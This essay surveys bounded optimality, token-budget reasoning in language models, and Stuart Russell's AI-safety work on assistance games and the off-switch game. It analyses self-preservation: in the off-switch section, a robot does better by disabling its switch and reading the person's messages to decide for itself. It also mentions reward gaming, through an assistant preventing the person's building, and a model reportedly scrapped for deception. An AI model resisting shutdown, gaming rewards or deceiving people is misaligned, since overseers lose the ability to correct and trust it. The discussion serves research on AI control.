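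They also compared their methods with UCB1, a rule that game programmers had borrowed from the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler who tries a poor machine loses money, so UCB1 tends to avoid options that look poor. But a simulation takes the same amount of computation whichever option it examines, and a poor-looking option may be worth checking. UCB1 also has no rule for when to stop. When the number of simulations was fixed at between 200 and 2,000, UCB1 did considerably worse than policies based on the value of information.

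In 2012, before neural networks transformed computer Go, the team also modified Pachi, a program that plays the board game. Pachi's standard search used UCB1 to decide which continuations to simulate. The new version chose simulations at the current position by their estimated value and saved unused ones for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulated games available per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard search. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations per move.

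Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, let a program learn how to value computations. The benefit of continuing to think is normally at least the benefit of one more computation and at most the benefit of knowing everything. Their method estimates it as a weighted mix of such quantities, minus a weighted cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error. They tested it on three tasks:

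- In deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the optimum, and on average 20% better than one-step lookahead.
- In dividing simulations among two to five options, it reached 99.1% of the optimal score.
- In planning a route through a branching tree of rewards, it reached 98.4% of the optimum on trees small enough for the researchers to calculate one.

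They also simulated an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hit. Each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing the next one took about one to three milliseconds. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

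This method comes close to bounded optimality in form, because training searches for the policy with the best average score. But the candidate policies differ in only three independent numbers, so they make up a tiny fraction of the programs the machine could run.

### How language models ration their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The computation this takes depends on the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that follows Russell and Wefald closely. The reward for a chain of reasoning is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained this way reason longer about harder problems.

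Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 points in the quickest mode and falls as the response gets longer. In the short mode it starts at 1.2 and falls more slowly, and in the long mode it is always 1. The quickest mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, the short mode from there to about 3,000, and the long mode beyond that.

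On 500 competition mathematics problems it had not trained on, the model's average response fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On easier school problems, it used 76% fewer tokens. An earlier version with two modes failed on a number puzzle called Countdown. The puzzles were all about equally difficult, so varying the effort brought no benefit and the model came to use only one mode.

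In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when all the questions on an exam share one token limit. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value beside each question. A good strategy would be to start with questions that earn many points for little work.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, they tended to spend less effort on later questions (a correlation of −0.48), and effort was only weakly related to point value (0.11). When Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and made them worth the least, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

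Telling the models to plan helped them spread their effort. On the 20-question exams, the five open-weight models seriously attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but still gave little weight to point values. Without the planning instruction, all seven models scored an average of 5 points lower on these exams than when each question had an equal, separate budget, and every model's score dropped. The study did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

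Training can improve this kind of rationing. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) teaches models to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and to skip problems not worth attempting, which raises scores under tight budgets. However, Fan and colleagues point out that these models still take the problems in a fixed order.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a controller. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that reviews the work so far, proposes next steps, judges which is worth its share of the budget, and assigns it to other model calls. The controller's own calls count against the same budget. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to reconstruct software, the system scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5. A simpler controller using the same model scored 63.7%, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0%. With small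 budgets, the extra deliberation could use up more of the budget than it was worth.

Dahal and colleagues control computation with a language model that follows written instructions, and they do not optimize a program. The model judges the value of each step in words instead of calculating it. Kassenaar and colleagues come closer to Russell's definition because training changes the program to raise its average reward. But they search only among settings of one neural network, and the reward includes a penalty for using tokens, whose size they set themselves. Neither study shows that its program is the best one for the machine.

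### Human errors as good use of a limited brain

Cognitive scientists have applied the same reasoning to people, under the names computational rationality and resource rationality. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, builds on Russell and Subramanian to define a resource-rational person as one who uses the best mental strategy a human brain can run, once the time and effort it takes are counted against it. This could explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people already had in mind. In Lieder's model, people adjust the number step by step and stop when more accuracy is not worth the time. The model predicted that anchoring would increase when time was penalized more heavily and decrease when errors were, and two experiments confirmed this. Lieder also argues that people overestimate the frequency of extreme events because someone who can imagine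 only a few outcomes should concentrate on those that matter most. Researchers can make such explanations fit almost any error by revising the assumed limits of the brain when a prediction fails. But the explanations can also reveal real shortcomings. In one set of choices between gambles, Lieder found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

### Das's two objections

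Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design but sees two difficulties in achieving it. The designer has to choose a distribution of problems to optimize for, and the right choice is not obvious. Finding the best program is intractable even when the designer knows the distribution.

Russell and Subramanian's three-procedure example, in which r2 alone ties with the sequence r1r2, shows how much the distribution of deadlines can matter. Suppose the designer assumed that deadlines were spread over ten seconds, but they all fall within the first four. Then r2 alone never finishes in time and scores 0, while r1r2 has an answer from r1 after 2 seconds and scores 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.10. Both programs were bounded-optimal for the distribution the designer assumed, so the definition provides no basis for choosing r1r2, the safer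 program.

The problem is greater for an agent with many tasks, such as holding conversations, ordering food and buying plane tickets. These tasks share one machine, so the best program overall may not be the best for any single task. To find the best overall program, the designer has to know how often each task will arise. Das recommends testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible, which reduces the risk of a bad guess but does not remove it.

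To show how hard it is to find the best program, Das describes an agent that makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns the right answer after each one. Full Bayesian updating would take too long. Many other learning methods are faster, but none is clearly best across different subjects.

Das also offers the partial reply that designing a program is a one-time optimization problem, whereas a metalevel-rational agent faces a new one at every decision. In the tornado experiment, for example, Callaway and colleagues trained their policy once, for 20 cities and 50 simulations, without using any of the manager's 24 hours. They then used it for both 10 and 30 cities.

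This reply justifies spending a lot of time on design, but it doesn't make it possible to find the best program. Even for the eight-megabyte chess computer, no amount of later use could justify a search through all the possible programs. The reply is also weaker for agents that must learn as they act. Das points out that such an agent cannot practise on an offline model of its world first, so its mistakes have immediate consequences.

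Das accepts that the burden has only moved to the designer, and proposes that designers stop trying to prove optimality and use the best program anyone has found so far. This standard is much weaker but practical, because designers can compare two programs on the same machine and the same problems without knowing how far either falls short of the optimum.

### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

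Bounded optimality is an external standard for agents, based on how well an agent's program scores. It does not specify what the agent should believe about a calculation it has no time to finish.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Most people would take the 0.6, because they can't predict the digit better than by guessing.

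Bounded optimality does not help a designer build a program for this one choice. A program that always takes the bet is optimal if the digit is 1, and one that always takes the 0.6 is optimal if the digit is 0. Both programs are short and fast, but the designer can't tell which is better without knowing the digit. The designer could give each possibility a probability of 1/2, but that is already a belief about an unfinished calculation, and the definition of bounded optimality does not supply it.

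Ordinary probability theory does not supply it either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that the laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. An agent may need a long calculation to discover that two statements are equivalent, and its estimates will break these laws until it finishes. Russell and Wefald had made the same point about time-limited estimates in 1991.

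Oesterheld and colleagues address the problem with a theory of learning. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses, which could be, for example, all eight-megabyte programs. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher, on average, than the rewards it receives.
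- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a new, remote digit of π or take a guaranteed payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and predicts x. It is always right, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, this hypothesis does better than its prediction on average, so the agent must also estimate at least 1/2. Since the agent cannot keep overestimating, it has to earn these amounts, which requires learning to bet when x is below 1/2 and to take the payment when x is above 1/2.

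Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can run such an agent in only slightly more time than the hypotheses require. In every round, their algorithm auctions the choice of option among the hypotheses. It follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, deducts the predicted reward from that hypothesis's balance and adds the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money.

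These agents are easier to construct than bounded-optimal ones, but their guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can lose any finite number of bets at the start and still meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could show how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

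## Bounded optimality and Russell's later work on AI safety

A bounded-optimal program is best only relative to a utility function, which Russell and Subramanian took as given. In their theorems, they rank programs by their scores on this function without considering whether it measures what people want.

If it doesn't, a better program can do more harm. Suppose a designer scores a video recommender by how often people click on what it shows them. At one point it can choose from three videos:

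| Video | Chance of a click | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 |
| B | 40% | 1 |
| C | 60% | −5 |

One program is so slow that it assesses only videos A and B, and it shows B. A better program for the same machine assesses all three videos in the same time and shows C. The designer's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but the viewer loses 5 instead of gaining 1. A proof that the second program is bounded-optimal could still be correct.

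Russell makes a similar complaint about social media in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, though the example above is not his. Algorithms that maximize clicks can adjust to people's tastes, but over time they can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks this may be contributing to political polarization.

### From King Midas to the standard model

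Russell was already thinking about how to control intelligent machines when he worked on bounded optimality. In the 2017 talk, he recalled that in 1994 he could see the danger of building systems smarter than people but did not understand exactly why control would fail.

By 2017 Russell had an answer, which he credited to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener had seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play better than Samuel himself, and in 1960 he warned that people who give a machine a purpose must be sure it is the one they really want. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, because his food turned to gold too. Russell also mentioned Marvin Minsky's example of a machine told to calculate as many digits of π as possible, which converts the whole planet into a computer to do it.

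Russell discussed bounded optimality and the control problem in the same talk without connecting them, but a connection follows from the definitions. The closer a program comes to bounded optimality, the more effectively it pursues the objective its designer chose, even if that objective is bad.

In the essay, Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people define an objective and build a machine to achieve it. Route planners that minimize a cost function and programs that learn by maximizing rewards both fit this description. Bounded optimality does too, although Russell does not mention it in the essay. It accounts for the machine's limited time and memory but still takes the objective as given.

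Russell traces the error to a definition of intelligence that suits people better than machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, and they are entitled to objectives of their own. Machines are not, so they should pursue ours, which we can seldom state completely and correctly. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* therefore proposed three principles:

1. The machine's sole aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
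2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from how people behave.

AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine could be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they kept treating the objective as known. That assumption is harmless if the machine can never learn more about the objective, because it can average the possible objectives and treat the average as fixed. This shortcut is not valid if the machine can get evidence about what people want.

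### Assistance games

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) asked what mathematical problem people would be glad to have a machine solve, no matter how well the machine solved it. He began the 1995 paper with a similar question about which property AI systems should have. Russell did not compare the two questions, but both times he looked for a formal definition that engineers could safely adopt as a goal.

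His later answer is the assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ. The person knows θ and the robot does not. If the person is building a house in a video game, for example, θ could be the plan of the house. The two players together try to maximize

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ)]

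where s_t is the state at step t, h_t and r_t are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The person's policy, π_H, can depend on θ. The robot's policy, π_R, can depend only on what the robot has observed.

The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises them as it watches the person. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the starting probabilities, so the person can work out what the robot will conclude from an action and may act partly to teach it. What the robot should conclude depends on the person's whole policy. The robot learns little from a block placed in one corner if the person places blocks at random, but a good deal if the person always begins with the outline.

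Much of the 1995 framework still applies to this model. If the person's policy is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, attribute this result to Shah and colleagues. The person's preferences can then count as a part of the environment that the robot cannot perceive, which Russell and Subramanian's definitions allow. So every finite machine has a bounded-optimal program for such a game, though Russell does not say this in the essay or the talks.

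Russell gave up the assumption that the designer can write down the correct utility function. The designer now has to supply a probability for each possible set of preferences and a model of how people act on them. Das's objection about choosing the right distribution of problems therefore also applies to assistance games.

### The off-switch game

A machine does not need an instinct for self-preservation to resist shutdown because, as Russell wrote in 2016, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a robot would do better to leave its off switch working.

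The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either switch it off or let it go ahead. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to book a non-refundable flight. It assigns a 70% probability to the booking being worth 10 to the person and a 30% probability to it being worth −10. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person always makes the right choice, the booking goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

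The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Here Δ is 7 − 4 = 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

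The result depends on the robot treating the switch as a source of information. A robot that took 4 as the final value of the booking would treat a press of the switch as a random failure. If it expected a press 30% of the time, it would value waiting at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and do better by disabling the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Russell had valued computations in the same way in his earlier work on metareasoning, though the paper does not cite that work.

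The calculation changes if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the person presses the switch wrongly, or wrongly fails to press it, with the same probability in both cases:

| Robot's choice | Person never errs | Person errs 20% of the time | Person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Announce and wait | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the person errs less than 30% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it booked the flight without waiting. If the robot were 95% sure that the booking was good, the limit would drop to 5%.

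The main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that a robot's reason to defer may fade just as it becomes more capable, because it will grow more certain of a person's preferences as it learns about them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot has less reason to allow shutdown when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

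Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that deferring to a person is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. If the robot really knows better, overriding the person serves the person's interests.

The reply works only if the robot's confidence is justified. A robot that assigns zero probability to the person's true preferences will never correct that mistake by the ordinary rules of probability, whatever it observes. But adding uncertainty as a precaution makes the robot less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that inducing it to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

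They also concede that the switch is the only source of information in their game. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6, but the robot could learn the right answer by reading the person's messages. Disabling the switch, reading the messages and deciding for itself would then be worth 7.

### What a mistake reveals

The person in these games has limited time and memory too. A chess player who makes a losing move usually wanted to win but failed to see the opponent's reply. A machine that infers preferences from behaviour needs some model of such failures, or it will conclude that the player wanted to lose.

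For example, a machine might start with a 95% probability that a player wants to win and 5% that the player wants to lose, perhaps to please a child. The player then makes a losing move. If the machine assumes that people play perfectly, someone trying to win could not have made that move, so the machine becomes certain that the player wants to lose. If it assumes instead that a player trying to win makes such a move 10% of the time and one trying to lose does so 90% of the time, the probability that the player wants to lose rises only to 32%.

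Bounded optimality could supply a model of this kind. A machine that knew how long the player had to think could calculate what the best program for a human brain would do in that time, and predict that the player would make the same mistakes. In the 2017 talk, Russell noted that many researchers now interpret human irrationality this way, but he did not apply the idea to learning preferences. In 2024, he called it "really important" to understand how real people fall short of rationality in assistance games.

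Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, tested several models of human behaviour in the building game Minecraft. A player had to build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant did not know which house. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions.

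Two models assumed that people choose nearly the best action for their goal. Both predicted real actions badly and built much faster than people did, finishing at least 99% of the house on average after ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. A model that imitated the recorded actions predicted people's moves much better but had completed only 41% by then, apparently because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with looking ahead predicted moves nearly as well and completed 75%.

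The researchers then trained an assistant to work with this combined model. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections: when a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

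The experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem because the researchers knew the participants' goal. The participants could see a blueprint of the house they were to build, so the researchers could identify any departure from it as a mistake. In ordinary life, a machine can observe only people's behavior, and more than one combination of preferences and mistakes can explain that behavior.

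The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for an error-prone person illustrates this. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more frequent errors. The formula depends only on the ratio U/β. Someone for whom the action is worth 10, with a β of 5, allows it 88% of the time. So does someone for whom it is worth 20, with a β of 10. The formula even gives 88% for an action worth −10 if β is −5, which would describe a person who tends to choose the opposite of what they want. Watching thousands of such decisions would determine the ratio more precisely without revealing which description was true.

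The machine therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a person's tastes and errors as a single hidden type, and assumes that the machine knows the general distribution of each. Such assumptions let the machine separate preference from error in the behavior it observes, but it will separate them incorrectly if the assumptions are wrong. Assuming that people are bounded-optimal has the same weakness, because the assumed limits of the brain may be wrong.

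### Assistance games in practice

The favourable theorems about assistance games describe a robot that solves the game exactly, which is usually too hard to do. Russell and Subramanian's objection to perfect rationality also applies to this newer model, because a proof about the ideal robot does not necessarily hold for a program that approximates it.

In the Minecraft study, a standard learning algorithm, PPO, received the same shared reward as the successful assistant but learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant could then earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

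Theorists are also extending the model to people whose preferences change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated rounds in which the person's preference may differ each time. The assistant sees the person's action but never the preference behind it. The paper measures the joint success of the person and the assistant, since either can cause a failure.

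Applying assistance games to chatbots was still a proposal in 2025, when Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating each message as an action and giving a simulated user a task that the assistant cannot see. A second language model, which knows the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to fool the user, because that would not satisfy the judge.

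Russell said in the 2024 talk that assistance games were not ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. He also changed his criticism to fit language models, which learn largely by imitating people instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Human behaviour is driven by goals, so he expects a system that imitates it to acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. His example was a chatbot trying to persuade someone to marry it. He argued from general principles and did not present an experiment.

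### Russell's position in 2026

Russell still recommends building machines that are uncertain about their goals. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), a summary of a November interview, he added that a machine lacking information should put humanity's interests ahead of its individual user's. The simplest assistance game cannot express this rule because it has only one person. In the essay, Russell had listed how to weigh different people's interests as an open problem.

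His public statements now focus largely on what companies should have to prove. In the 2024 talk, he said that developers should make AI safe by construction instead of building it first and making it safe later. Because "safe" is too vague to prove in general, he proposed red lines that prohibit specific behaviors, such as systems copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems would not cross these lines, and hardware would not run software without a proof. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview from January, he again said that companies must prove that advanced AI is safe and benefits people, while acknowledging that safety is hard to define.

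Russell does not expect companies to slow down by themselves. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports his view that the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone. Russell therefore wants governments to act. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. Russell responded, "I think it's about time" (quoted in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*).

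In the November interview, Russell also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he considers necessary but hard to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher or disable, and could not escape by copying itself. In the off-switch game, the robot leaves its switch alone because doing so raises its expected score, but the code would also have to stop machines without that incentive.
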